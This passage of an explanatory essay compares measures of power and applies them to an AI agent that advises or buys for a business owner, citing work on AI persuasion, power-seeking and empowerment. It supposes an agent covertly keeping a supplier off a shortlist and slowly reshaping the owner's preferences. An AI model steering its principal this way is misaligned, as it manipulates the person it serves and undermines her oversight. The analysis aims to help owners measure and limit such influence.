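The effort needed to persuade someone limits influence much as it limits resources. An adviser who can persuade the owner with a single line can influence more decisions in a week than one who has to write a three-day report, even if M is 0.8 for both. Influence also depends on what the owner would lose by ignoring the advice. Suppose C charges $9,000 for what A sells at $10,000. The owner loses $1,000 if she ignores a recommendation to buy from C. If the two prices were equal, ignoring it would cost her nothing,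 and the same M of 0.8 would be a much weaker hold over her because she might stop listening at any time.

For Bachrach and Baratz, A has power over B only if the two are in conflict and B gives in for fear of losing something he values more than what he would gain by holding out. Without such a threat, A has only influence.

They illustrate this with an armed sentry who orders three men to halt. The first, a soldier, stops because he believes in obeying sentries, and would have stopped even if the sentry had been unarmed. The second, a saboteur, runs for the gate and dies. The sentry has power over neither of them, since the soldier wasn't responding to the gun and the saboteur didn't comply. The third man wants to die and walks on so that the sentry will shoot him. This man exercises power over the sentry, because the sentry would face disgrace and prison if he failed to fire.

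M can represent the soldier's case without a separate definition. The order has an M near 1, since he would have walked in if nobody had spoken. Adding the gun to the order has an M of 0. Bachrach and Baratz give a reason to care about the difference, which is that a sentry who relies on respect can lose his gun and still stop people. Under their definition, an AI agent that only gives advice has no power. That seems too narrow for an owner who wants to know what determines her purchases, so "influence" covers both cases here.

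### Rival measures of influence

Riker compared M with four other formal measures that social scientists had proposed by 1964. He concluded that the five definitions had at least four distinct meanings, and that a more general formula was unlikely to reconcile them.

The psychologist Dorwin Cartwright's measure is the closest to Dahl's. It subtracts B's resistance from the strongest push A can give B towards doing something, and it doesn't use probabilities. The sociologist Georg Karlsson measured how far one person can raise or lower another's welfare. March measured how far a person can narrow the range of possible outcomes. The fifth measure is the Shapley-Shubik voting index.

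These measures can give very different results, as in the purchasing case. Suppose the owner doesn't mind whether A or B supplies her. Under DELEGATION, the agent can switch the order to B with certainty, so M is 1. On Karlsson's measure its power over her is 0, because she is equally well off either way. Riker adds that Karlsson's kind of power and March's can move in opposite directions. Someone with a great ability to punish others may drive them to unite against him, and so lose control of what happens.

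Riker also considers three people who have equal chances of determining a group's decision but cannot influence one another. The Shapley-Shubik index gives each of them a third of the power, and March's measure rates them as equal. The measures of Dahl, Cartwright and Karlsson all give them zero, because none of them can get another to do anything.

He traced the disagreement to two ideas of cause. The first treats a cause as a recipe, something a person can do to produce a result. M is a recipe in this sense, and it may easily turn out that nobody has one. The second treats a cause as the full set of conditions that were necessary and sufficient for the result. Every outcome has such a set, so power never disappears from the system. Riker preferred the second idea, though he admitted that his first impulse was to stop using the word "power" altogether.

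His preference makes sense for someone who wants to explain why a committee decided as it did. The recipe is more useful for an owner deciding what to let an agent do, because she wants to know what the agent could change by acting and doesn't need a full account of what led to each order.

### Control of the agenda

Bachrach and Baratz based their objection to Dahl's study of New Haven on what they called nondecision-making, the practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures.

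An agent can do something similar with a shortlist. Left alone, an owner would collect quotes from all four suppliers and buy from C, the cheapest. Instead, she asks an agent to collect the quotes and show her the best two. It shows her A and B, and she picks the cheaper, so C loses an order it would certainly have won. Measured against what she would have done without the agent, the M for keeping C out is 1. This influence would not appear in a log of recommendations accepted and refused, because the agent made no recommendation.

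An omission can occur without anyone exercising control. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objects that Bachrach and Baratz fail to separate nondecisions that someone covertly brings about from those that result from a general bias in how a system works. C may be missing from the shortlist because the agent left it out, or because C has never put its prices online. The owner loses the same bargain in both cases, but a change in the agent's aims would bring C back only in the first.

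### Shaping what people want

In *Power: A Radical View*, Lukes added a third possibility, arguing that the most effective way to prevent a conflict may be to shape people's beliefs and desires so that they never want anything inconvenient. He called Dahl's approach one-dimensional because, as *Lukes on power* (2010) summarises it, that approach treats whoever prevails in the decision as the powerful person.

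It is hard to know what people would have wanted if nobody had shaped their wants. Lukes discussed Matthew Crenson's study of Gary, Indiana, where steelworkers put up with dangerously polluted air, apparently against their own interests. Baldwin objects that Lukes reached this conclusion by assuming that cleaner air would not have led to job losses. If it would have, the workers may have preferred to keep their wages. The political scientist James Scott raised a different doubt, arguing that people under domination often pretend to consent in public and express their real opinions when their masters can't hear.

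Baldwin defends Dahl's concept on the shaping of wants as well as agenda control. Dahl had written about both with Charles Lindblom in 1953, and he later showed how one might derive some 14,000 types of influence, which makes it hard to call his view one-dimensional. Lukes conceded in 2015 that Dahl's 1957 definition covers all three forms of power, but he found it too broad to guide research.

The definition does cover the shaping of wants, since getting someone to want something is a way of changing what she does. But Lukes's point still complicates the calculation of M. Suppose the agent praises B every month for a year, until the owner prefers B and orders from it without any advice. In the thirteenth month, she will order from B whether or not the agent speaks. M for that month is 1 − 1 = 0, even though the agent has succeeded in changing her preference. If the baseline is instead an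 owner who never had an agent, M is 1. Anyone measuring influence over wants therefore has to specify when the comparison starts.

### How influence grows and fades

On this view, a party gains power whenever its actions start to have more effect on what someone else does. More resources can increase that effect, and so can a good record. If the owner starts following 90% of the agent's recommendations instead of 80%, the agent's M for each of B, C and D rises to 0.9, even though its budget is still zero. The agent can also gain scope by advising on a new subject, such as hiring. Dahl held that a power relation requires some connection between the parties, so an agent gains influence when it gets a channel to someone it couldn't reach before, and loses that influence when the owner closes the channel.

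Threats are a less dependable source of power. According to Bachrach and Baratz, a threat works only if the person threatened understands what the threatener wants, regards the penalty as a loss, cares more about that loss than about what he would give up by complying, and believes that the threatener will act. A president who threatens to campaign against a congressman achieves nothing if the congressman expects the campaigning to win him votes. Indian protesters could sit on railway tracks because they correctly judged that the British would not run them over.

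Influence can also fall because of what other people do. If the owner hires a second adviser and leaves A only when both advisers name the same supplier, the first agent's M shrinks, although its advice is as good as before. Suppose the second adviser agrees with the first agent half the time, whatever the first agent recommends, and the owner still follows 80% of the recommendations they share. M then drops from 0.8 to 0.4.

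### Experiments on AI persuasion

Researchers now run experiments to measure how much AI systems can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first posted in June, reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Most of the researchers work at Oxford or at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

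In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. The platform then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, without telling them which, or to a control chat with an AI about a non-political topic. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the proposal again.

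Random assignment avoids the problem that made the Senate study fail, because the groups differ only by chance before they talk to anyone. The control chat provides the baseline. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Most of the groups of persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters were also paid to prepare.

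| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points above control | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but it made no statistically significant difference to how persuasive they were. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters.

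The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Across all the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People seemed largely unable to tell when a persuader's claims were false.

The fourth experiment measured an action. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

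These are large effects for such short conversations, but they mostly faded. In September 2026, the researchers resurveyed 2,782 people from the first three experiments, five to ten months after they took part. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a level too small to detect. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

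In Dahl's terms, the experiments measure the amount of influence the AI had through particular means and over a narrow scope. The debaters had chosen the ten proposals they could argue for most persuasively, so the AI might be less persuasive on other proposals. The participants were paid to sit through a conversation with a stranger, which Hackenburg and colleagues note is hard to reproduce elsewhere. A shift of 13 points on a scale of agreement also doesn't mean that 13% more people would do what the AI argued for.

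The owner in the purchasing case follows her agent for different reasons. She asked for its advice, and she may accept a recommendation without reading an argument for it. Her 80% could therefore be far higher than what a persuasive stranger would achieve, or it could fall sharply after one bad delivery. One conversation isn't enough to tell which, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

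The experiments also show that skill at persuasion is different from control over how it is used. The researchers chose which proposals the AI would argue for, so the changes in opinion served their goal rather than the AI's. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasive AI could strengthen whoever can afford to deploy it, or the companies that decide which positions their models will defend. Similarly, an agent that argues brilliantly for whichever supplier the owner names helps her persuade others, but it gains influence over her purchasing only when it can choose the supplier itself.

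## Power as the range of outcomes within reach

The third view is that a party's power is the range of outcomes it could bring about. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) introduce the idea in *Empowerment* by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes even if they had no bottle to open, because the corkscrew gives them one more thing they could do. They would also rather be rich than poor, and free than in prison, whatever they currently want.

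This view suits the study of AI agents because an owner may not know what goal her agent will have, but she can still ask how well it could achieve each goal it might have. Abizadeh's test is whether an outcome would come about if the agent favoured it, and it applies to one outcome at a time. POWER and empowerment each combine the results for all outcomes into a single number.

### What people are able to do

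The economist Amartya Sen developed a similar idea, the capability approach, to assess people's wellbeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) describes a capability as something a person can do or be if she chooses, such as travelling or being well nourished, and a functioning as a capability she has realised. A citizen who could easily vote but stays at home has the capability to vote but not the functioning.

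In a 1979 lecture, Sen compared two people with the same resources, one of whom uses a wheelchair. The wheelchair user can go only where a wheelchair can go, and she has to spend money on the chair that the other person can spend on something else. A count of resources misses both differences, and a net measure like Beckley's would capture only the second. Legal permission isn't enough for a capability either. A woman with the right to vote can't use it if the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport.

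Some writers on capabilities count only abilities that people have reason to value. Others also count harmful ones, such as the ability to pollute or to kill. A measure of power needs the broader definition, because an agent's owner wants to know both the good and the damage it could do.

### Counting options

The simplest way to measure a range of options is to count them. Pattanaik and Xu, in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible axioms leave no alternative. In terms of the purchasing case, the axioms are:

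1. Any two sets with one option each offer the same freedom. Being stuck with supplier A is no freer than being stuck with D.
2. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

By the first axiom, {A} and {C} tie, so adding B to both shows that {A, B} and {B, C} tie. {B} and {D} also tie, so adding C to both shows that {B, C} and {C, D} tie. {A, B} therefore ties with {C, D}, and the same reasoning shows that all pairs tie. By the second axiom, every pair ranks above every single option. The argument extends to larger sets, so only the number of options matters. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this a "naive principle".

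The result is hard to accept when some options are worthless or nearly identical. If B, C and D are three trading names of one warehouse, a buyer choosing among A, B, C and D has only two suppliers, but they are counted as four. A supplier that never delivers also counts as much as one that does. The philosopher Bernard Williams similarly argued that a choice between two equally good brands of washing liquid adds very little to anyone's life.

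*Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010) surveys the alternatives. One is to value a set of options by its best option. Worthless options then add no value, but the rule ignores everything except the best one. Foster gives the example of Jill, a new graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. By the best-option rule, she is as free when engineering is the only career open to her as when she can also choose among dozens of others.

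That seems wrong if Jill might change her mind. Another approach considers several preferences she might have, and counts one set as offering at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's under every preference. Variety now has value because different preferences would lead her to choose different careers. However, this rule leaves many pairs of sets unranked, because one set may be better if she prefers engineering and the other if she prefers teaching.

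The economist Kenneth Arrow removed these gaps in 1995. He gave each possible utility function a probability, found the value of the best option under each, and averaged the results. Foster notes that if every ordering of the options is possible and equally likely, Arrow's average can reduce to Pattanaik and Xu's count.

### Averaging over goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) applies the same kind of average to an agent that moves between states over time. It defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals and represents each goal by a reward function *R*. The optimal value V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect from state *s* when its goal is *R*. The mean of V*(s) over many reward functions is the average optimal value.

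A dead end is a state the agent can never leave. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, a dead end's reward is 1/2 on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward that recurs forever is worth ten times its amount, so the dead end's average optimal value is 5.

Now suppose the agent can either stay in its starting state or move to one other state and remain there. It chooses the state with the higher reward. The higher of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average, because two random points cut the line from 0 to 1 into three pieces of equal average length, and two of the pieces lie below the higher point. By the same reasoning, the highest of *k* numbers is *k*/(*k* + 1) on average. The agent first receives the reward of its starting state, which is 1/2 on average, and then later rewards worth 9 × 2/3 = 6 on average, so the average optimal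 value is 6.5.

Turner and colleagues identify two problems with using these totals as a measure of power. Both include the reward of the starting state, but the agent had no control over where it started. The totals also grow without limit as the discount factor approaches 1. At 0.99, they are 50 and 66.5, though the agent's options are the same as before. POWER corrects both problems:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)],

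where γ is the discount factor. Subtracting R(s) removes the starting reward. The weights on the remaining periods are γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes the weights add up to 1, so POWER is a weighted average of the reward per period.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the multiplier is 1/9. POWER is (5 − 0.5)/9 = 1/2 for the dead end and (6.5 − 0.5)/9 = 2/3 for the lasting choice. Both values are the same with a discount factor of 0.99.

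An option that the agent can use only part of the time adds some POWER, but less than one it can always use. Suppose the agent can visit a second state but has to come straight back. Even if the second state is better for its goal, the agent can be there only every other period. POWER is then (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

When every state's reward is an independent random number, as here, a set of *k* permanent outcomes has a POWER of *k*/(*k* + 1). Only the number of outcomes matters, so POWER ranks these sets in the same order as Pattanaik and Xu's ranking, but each new outcome adds less than the one before. A second outcome adds 0.17, and a tenth adds less than 0.01.

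But the formula doesn't require independent rewards. If C is another name for B, we can give both the same reward under every goal. Adding C to A and B then leaves POWER at 2/3 instead of raising it to 3/4. If a supplier never delivers, we can set its reward to 0 under every goal, so it adds nothing to POWER. Setting rewards this way answers both objections to counting, as long as whoever calculates POWER already knows which options are alike and which are useless.

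### How much an action can determine

Empowerment is defined without a reward function. Klyubin and colleagues introduced it in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent can influence what it later perceives. They treated an action as a signal sent into the world and a later observation as the signal received.

Let *A* be the agent's action and *S* the later state. H(S) is the uncertainty about the later state in bits, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who knows which action the agent took. The difference is the amount of information that the action carries into the later state. Empowerment is the largest difference the agent could produce by any way of choosing its actions:

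empowerment = maximum of [H(S) − H(S|A)].

Communications engineers call this quantity channel capacity, the fastest rate at which a noisy line can carry information reliably. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) explains that one part of the formula rewards a diversity of reachable states, and the other rewards the agent for being sure of where it will end up.

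If each action has only one possible result, the second term is zero. The first is largest when the agent makes all *k* reachable outcomes equally likely, so empowerment is log₂ *k* bits. That is 0 bits for one outcome, 1 bit for two and 2 bits for four. Salge and colleagues illustrate this with a maze of 100 cells in which an agent can move in four directions or stay still. In five steps, the agent can reach 11 cells from the most confined positions, which gives an empowerment of 3.46 bits, and 46 cells from the best positions, which gives 5.52 bits.

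The formula takes a maximum over what the agent could do, so an agent that always orders from A has the same empowerment as one that varies its orders. The action must also cause the later state. For example, the owner who checked prices herself would have placed the same orders without her agent, so the agent has zero empowerment over those orders, even though its recommendations share one bit of information with them.

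### Both measures in the purchasing case

We can calculate empowerment in the purchasing case by treating the supplier that gets the month's order as the outcome. Under DELEGATION, the agent can choose between A and B with certainty, so its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

Under ADVICE, the agent can recommend any of the four suppliers, but the owner still buys from A in 20% of the months when the agent recommends another. Suppose the agent recommends each supplier equally often. A then gets the order with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4, and each of the others gets it with probability 0.2. The uncertainty about the order is 1.92 bits. Once the recommendation is known, no uncertainty remains if it is A, and 0.72 bits remain if it is another supplier, for an average of 0.75 × 0.72 = 0.54 bits. The recommendation therefore provides 1.92 − 0.54 = 1.38 bits of information about the order.

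A different mix of recommendations might carry more information. The standard way to check is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which starts with equal probabilities and repeatedly shifts probability towards the actions whose results differ most from the average result. Here it ends up recommending A about 23% of the time and each of the others about 26%, because the owner often buys from A anyway. The gain is so small that empowerment is still 1.38 bits to two decimal places.

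For POWER, suppose that the first order settles the firm's supplier permanently, and that each supplier's worth to the agent's goal is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Under DELEGATION, the agent takes the better of A and B, so POWER is 2/3, or 0.67. Under ADVICE, it recommends the best of four suppliers, which is worth 4/5 on average. The owner follows the recommendation 80% of the time and otherwise buys from A, which is worth 1/2 on average:

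POWER = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74.

| | ADVICE | DELEGATION |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, in bits | 1.38 | 1 |
| POWER | 0.74 | 0.67 |

The agent has more power under ADVICE by both measures, whereas it had more under DELEGATION by the count of resources. Under ADVICE, having four suppliers within reach outweighs the risk that the owner won't listen.

This ranking depends on how often she follows the advice. ADVICE stays ahead on POWER as long as she follows more than about 56% of recommendations, and on empowerment if she follows more than about 61%. At 58%, POWER ranks ADVICE higher (0.674 against 0.667), while empowerment ranks it lower (0.95 bits against 1). The measures differ because an ignored recommendation still leaves the firm with A, which might suit the agent's goal quite well, and only POWER counts that benefit.

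### Good outcomes the agent doesn't control

POWER has a flaw, which is that it counts benefits the agent has no part in bringing about. If the owner never listens to the agent and gives it no budget, A gets every order. A is worth 1/2 to the agent's goal on average, so POWER is 0.5. Empowerment is zero, which is surely right for an agent that can't affect anything.

The flaw is worse where rewards are high. An agent in a dead end where rewards always fall between 0.8 and 1 has a POWER of 0.9, while an agent with a choice between two ordinary outcomes has only 0.67. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) argues that a power measure should track "steering, not luck", and rejects POWER partly for this reason.

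One reply is to give every state the same range of possible rewards, as Turner and colleagues do in their example. No state then has a higher average reward than another, so any difference in POWER must come from the options available. This is enough to rank two positions, but the agent that nobody listens to still scores 0.5.

A better reply for the owner is to subtract the score the agent's goal would have received without the agent. In the purchasing case, this baseline is 0.5 under both arrangements. Subtracting it leaves 0.24 for ADVICE, 0.17 for DELEGATION and 0 for an agent with no influence. The correction requires a baseline, which POWER alone does not, but without the correction an agent with no influence would score 0.5, which is hard to interpret.

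Even after the subtraction, the result still depends on which goals go into the average. If every goal the agent might have favours B and no other supplier, DELEGATION scores higher, 1 to 0.8. Turner and colleagues point out that some distributions of goals make even a dead end the most powerful state, which is partly why they prove theorems about which actions most goals favour.

Oberman instead proposes comparing attainable sets directly. One position is at least as powerful as another if its attainable set includes everything in the other's or, equivalently, if every goal can be achieved at least as well there. This comparison doesn't require deciding how likely each goal is. But a goal that favours B can be achieved better under DELEGATION, and one that favours C under ADVICE, so this method can't rank the two. It would rank ADVICE higher if the owner followed every recommendation.

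### Differences that nobody cares about

Empowerment avoids the problem of luck, but it counts every difference an agent can make to the outcome, however trivial. If the agent can put any one of 1,024 reference codes on an invoice, it has 10 bits of empowerment over the code, ten times what it gets from choosing between A and B, even if nobody ever reads the code.

An agent's measured empowerment also depends on what it can perceive. Salge and colleagues describe a simulated world with a box in the middle. When the agent can push the box but can't sense where it is, the agent's empowerment is the same everywhere. When it gains a sensor for the box, its empowerment rises near the box, although it can't do anything new. This makes sense for empowerment's original purpose of guiding an agent's own behaviour, but less sense for an owner, because an agent that emails her customers without ever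 seeing their replies could do a lot of harm while its measured empowerment stayed low.

The owner can fix both problems by choosing which outcomes to measure. She could measure the agent's empowerment over which supplier gets paid or what her customers receive, and leave out the invoice codes. But she then has to decide which differences matter, so empowerment is less independent of goals than its formula suggests. POWER requires the same decision, made through the choice of reward functions.

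Measuring empowerment also requires choosing how many steps ahead to look. Over a single step, an agent in a small locked room can have as much empowerment as one in an open field, if neither is next to a wall. Over a long enough horizon in the 100-cell maze, the agent can reach every cell from every other, so it has log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits wherever it stands. When an agent can do everything from everywhere, empowerment no longer distinguishes good positions from bad ones, a problem Salge and colleagues call the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".

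Turner and colleagues add that a measure of only the final state misses control over what happens on the way there. Suppose one agent picks supplier A or B in January and the firm must keep that supplier in February, while a second agent can choose again in February. If the outcome is February's supplier, each agent has 1 bit of empowerment, even though the second clearly has more control. If each supplier instead has a separate random reward for each month and the months are weighted equally, POWER is 0.62 for the first agent and 0.67 for the second. Turner and colleagues accept that empowerment could be adjusted to cover the whole path. The first agent would then have 1 bit and the second would have 2.

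Oberman also objects that bits are poorly suited to measuring loss. If a person's empowerment drops from 3 bits to 2, the 1-bit difference doesn't show how far she has fallen short of what she could have attained.

### Options the agent can't find

Turner and colleagues' measure, POWER, assumes that the agent follows the best possible policy for every goal. They point out a problem with this assumption. Anyone who buys a ticket for next week's lottery is free to choose the winning numbers, but it would be odd to conclude that every buyer has the power to win.

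They make the point precisely with an agent that can go left or right. The left side has two final destinations, both easy to reach. The right side has three, but two of them each require one exact action out of a number of possible actions written as a one followed by ten billion zeros. With rewards between 0 and 1, POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. But an agent that learns by trial and error would almost certainly never find the two rare actions. For that agent, the right side has only one destination and is worth 1/2, so it is better off going left.

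Turner and colleagues address this by replacing the best possible policy for each goal with the best one the agent knows. If the agent acts at random from the starting point, the adjusted POWER is 1/2. If it can reach the three easy destinations, the figure is 3/4, and if it can reach all five, it is 5/6.

Empowerment has a similar problem when the agent doesn't know the state of the world. Suppose an ordering system has two unlabelled buttons, one for supplier A and one for supplier B, and swaps them at random every month. To an observer who knows this month's arrangement, each button has a known result, so empowerment is 1 bit. But an agent that doesn't know the arrangement can't choose between the suppliers. Salge and colleagues therefore average over the states the agent can't tell apart before calculating the capacity. Each button then leads to A or B with equal probability, so empowerment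 is zero.

Adjusting for skill can reverse the ranking in the purchasing case. If the agent has never heard of C and D, its best option under ADVICE is to recommend the better of A and B. POWER then falls to 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.63, which is below the 0.67 for DELEGATION.

The unadjusted figures are still useful as a ceiling. An owner who doesn't know how capable her agent is, or who expects to replace it with a better one, may want to know what the best possible agent could do with the same access. To find out what her present agent can do, she needs the adjusted figure, which requires testing the agent.

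### How options are gained and lost

New access is the most direct way to gain power on this view. If the owner adds C to the list under DELEGATION, the agent's POWER rises from 0.67 to 0.75 and its empowerment from 1 bit to 1.58 bits. Both are then higher than under ADVICE. Aubret and colleagues note that money and social status also bring options.

Information and skill increase power without any new permission. An agent that learns which button orders from which supplier gains one bit of power. Losing a skill reduces power. Oberman gives the example of someone who relies on an assistant for driving directions and after a year can no longer work out the route alone. The roads haven't changed, but she can reach fewer destinations unaided.

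An agent can also create options by changing its surroundings. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), Salge, Glackin and Polani placed simulated agents in a block world inspired by Minecraft and had them act to increase their own empowerment. Agents with different bodies rebuilt the world in recognisably different ways. Agents that faced hazards changed their surroundings in ways that let them survive and move around more easily. The agents' goal is close to the rule of the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster: "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices."

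Losses of power matter most when they are irreversible. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move with certainty from either of two states to the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. For a patient agent with a discount factor of 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01, so the agent loses almost no POWER by taking a step it can undo on the next one.

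Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes a factory robot that damages expensive equipment because its designers gave it the wrong reward function. They can correct the function at once, but the equipment stays broken, which hinders many other goals they might have given the robot. Turner's proposed safeguard penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve a set of other goals while it does its task. In simple simulated worlds, this made agents cautious even when the other goals were random.

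A party can also lose options by choosing one of them. Under DELEGATION, the agent's POWER is 0.67 before it commits the firm to a permanent supplier. Afterwards it is 0.5, the value for a dead end, even if the agent got the supplier it wanted.

Other people can also take options away. If the owner notices that the agent keeps steering her towards C, she may stop listening. The agent's empowerment would then fall from 1.38 bits to zero, however good its advice was. Neither measure accounts for this possibility, because both treat her behaviour as a fixed feature of the agent's environment.

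## Power as what a party can secure against others

An agent's owner has aims of her own, and she may resist when the agent's aims differ from hers. On the fourth view, power is a relation between them and consists of what each could secure against the other's wishes.

### Dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that it is empty to call a person powerful without saying over whom, since someone may dominate one neighbour and defer to another. He therefore objected to studies that ranked community members by power, as if it were a personal trait. He also left wealth and skill out of his general theory because their worth changes from one relation to the next.

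He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries. This power comes from B's dependence on A. B is more dependent the more she wants what A can grant or withhold, and less dependent the more easily she can get it elsewhere. In symbols,

power of A over B = dependence of B on A.

The same equation holds with A and B swapped, so every relation contains two amounts of power, and the difference between them is one party's power advantage. Emerson rejected Hobbes's claim that equal powers opposed destroy each other. He contrasted a pair of casual friends with Leopold and Loeb, the inseparable students who committed a murder together in 1924. Power may be equal within each pair, but Leopold and Loeb could each get the other to do far more than the casual friends could.

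Emerson left researchers to find out how wanting something and lacking alternatives combine to make one party depend on another, so his theory gives no numbers until someone decides how to measure dependence. Dependence is easiest to measure when the parties are bargaining over money.

### What an outside option is worth

Suppose a contract between the owner's firm and supplier A would create a gain of $1,000 for them to divide. If neither has an alternative, each would accept almost any share, because without a deal it gets nothing. Each therefore depends on the other for the full $1,000.

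Now suppose the firm finds another supplier, whose contract would be worth $400 to it, while A still has no alternative to dealing with the firm. The firm will reject any deal with A that leaves it less than $400, so A can extract at most $600.

Bargaining theorists often predict the actual split by assuming that the parties share equally whatever a deal adds to what they could get without it. Here the deal adds $600, so the firm gets the $400 it could get without a deal plus $300, for a total of $700.

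| Alternatives | Firm's power over A | A's power over firm | Firm's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has one | $1,000 | $1,000 | $500 |
| Firm has one worth $400 | $1,000 | $600 | $700 |
| Both have one worth $400 | $600 | $600 | $500 |

In every row, the firm's share is $500 plus half its power advantage. When both sides have alternatives, the split is equal again, but neither can force the other to concede as much as before.

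Emerson counted the drawbacks of an alternative against it, such as an employee having to travel a long way to another job. If changing suppliers would cost the firm $150, its $400 alternative is worth $250, and the firm's share is $625.

In some models of bargaining, outside options have less effect. If the firm would get $500 by staying, its threat to leave for $400 is hard to believe, so in these models the split stays equal until the alternative is worth more than $500. In both kinds of model, a party can gain power over A without acquiring anything if its alternative becomes good enough, for example because another supplier opens nearby.

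### Restoring the balance

Emerson thought unequal relations were unstable, and illustrated this with two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with. They take turns choosing the game. Then a third child moves in and befriends A but not B. A now needs B less, and Emerson predicted that A would slowly come to dominate, even if none of the children understood why.

Since dependence has two factors and there are two parties, Emerson derived four ways to restore the balance. B can lose interest in playing together, or make other friends. B can make A care more about B's company, for instance by treating A as the leader. Or B can ally with the third child, so that A can no longer turn to one when the other refuses. Emerson saw the same process in the growth of trade unions.

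B might instead learn to like the games A insists on. Emerson called this cost reduction and treated it separately, because it makes giving in less painful without making B less dependent on A. If A made a new demand, B would be no better able to refuse it.

An owner who relies on an AI agent for market prices can use some of these methods. Learning the market herself or hiring a second adviser would give her an alternative to the agent. Flattery will help her only if the agent's goals include something she can supply.

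### Power that nobody uses

Suppose a supplier is the only source of a part that a firm can't do without. It has always delivered on time and never made a demand. On the philosopher Philip Pettit's account, the supplier still dominates the firm if it could cut off the supply whenever it liked.

Pettit belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which defines freedom as the absence of domination. Pettit (2009) contrasts this ideal with the view that people are free when others give them free rein. A rider who slackens the reins lets the horse go where it likes, but is still holding them. On the free-rein view, people are free as long as those who could interfere with impunity have no incentive to do so. A republican also wants something to prevent the interference if those incentives change.

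Dahl's measure is hard to apply to this case because A hasn't acted. In *Dahl's power and republican freedom* (2008), Pettit argues that Dahl's analysis needs only fairly minor corrections and an extension. Dahl looked for particular actions with particular effects. Pettit would also count power exercised in other ways, and effects that are not single events. For example, the firm might spend years avoiding anything that could annoy A, and no single order would reveal it. Pettit holds that the amended analysis can define domination, so republicans can build on Dahl's concept instead of replacing it.

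Thomas Simpson objects in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that nobody can be free in Pettit's sense. He argues that a people can avoid domination by its government only if it is strong enough to resist, but a people that strong could also dominate any one of its members.

Emerson's example of a university dean shows the same difficulty on a small scale. The dean can make a professor hand in his grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand. If the dean ordered him to polish the dean's car, the faculty would side with the professor. The group that protects him from the dean could therefore also turn on him. Simpson's argument is a serious problem for anyone trying to abolish domination altogether. It matters less for measurement, since one can still ask how many people would have to combine against the professor and how likely they are to do it.

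### Power as a guarantee

Oberman turns the republican idea into mathematics for an adviser that can only send messages. He sets four conditions on a measure of power:

1. It doesn't depend on how likely various goals are, since the person already has one.
2. It measures steering and not luck, a condition that POWER fails.
3. It gives an adviser zero power if its messages have no effect, and as much power as an agent acting directly if the person always obeys.
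4. It allows one to subtract what the person can attain now from what she could attain at the start, leaving a single number for her loss.

Oberman meets these conditions with separate measures for the adviser and the person. The adviser's power is the most it can shift the probabilities of what happens, for better or worse, from what they would have been without it. In the purchasing case, this is 0.8 under ADVICE and 1 under DELEGATION, which equals the largest M in each arrangement. Oberman describes Dahl's definition as a prose version of this measure.

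The person's power is what she can guarantee:

guarantee = max over her policies of [min over the adviser's messages of her result].

To calculate it, we find the messages that would lead to the worst result for her under each policy she could follow, then we choose the policy whose worst result is best. Her policy can't depend on what the messages say, but a share of her behaviour, which Oberman calls ε, follows the advice anyway.

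In his simplest example, a person repeatedly chooses between a hard task worth 1 to her and an easy one worth 0. On her own, she would always do the hard task. If the adviser recommends the easy one and she follows its advice with probability ε, her guarantee is 1 − ε per round.

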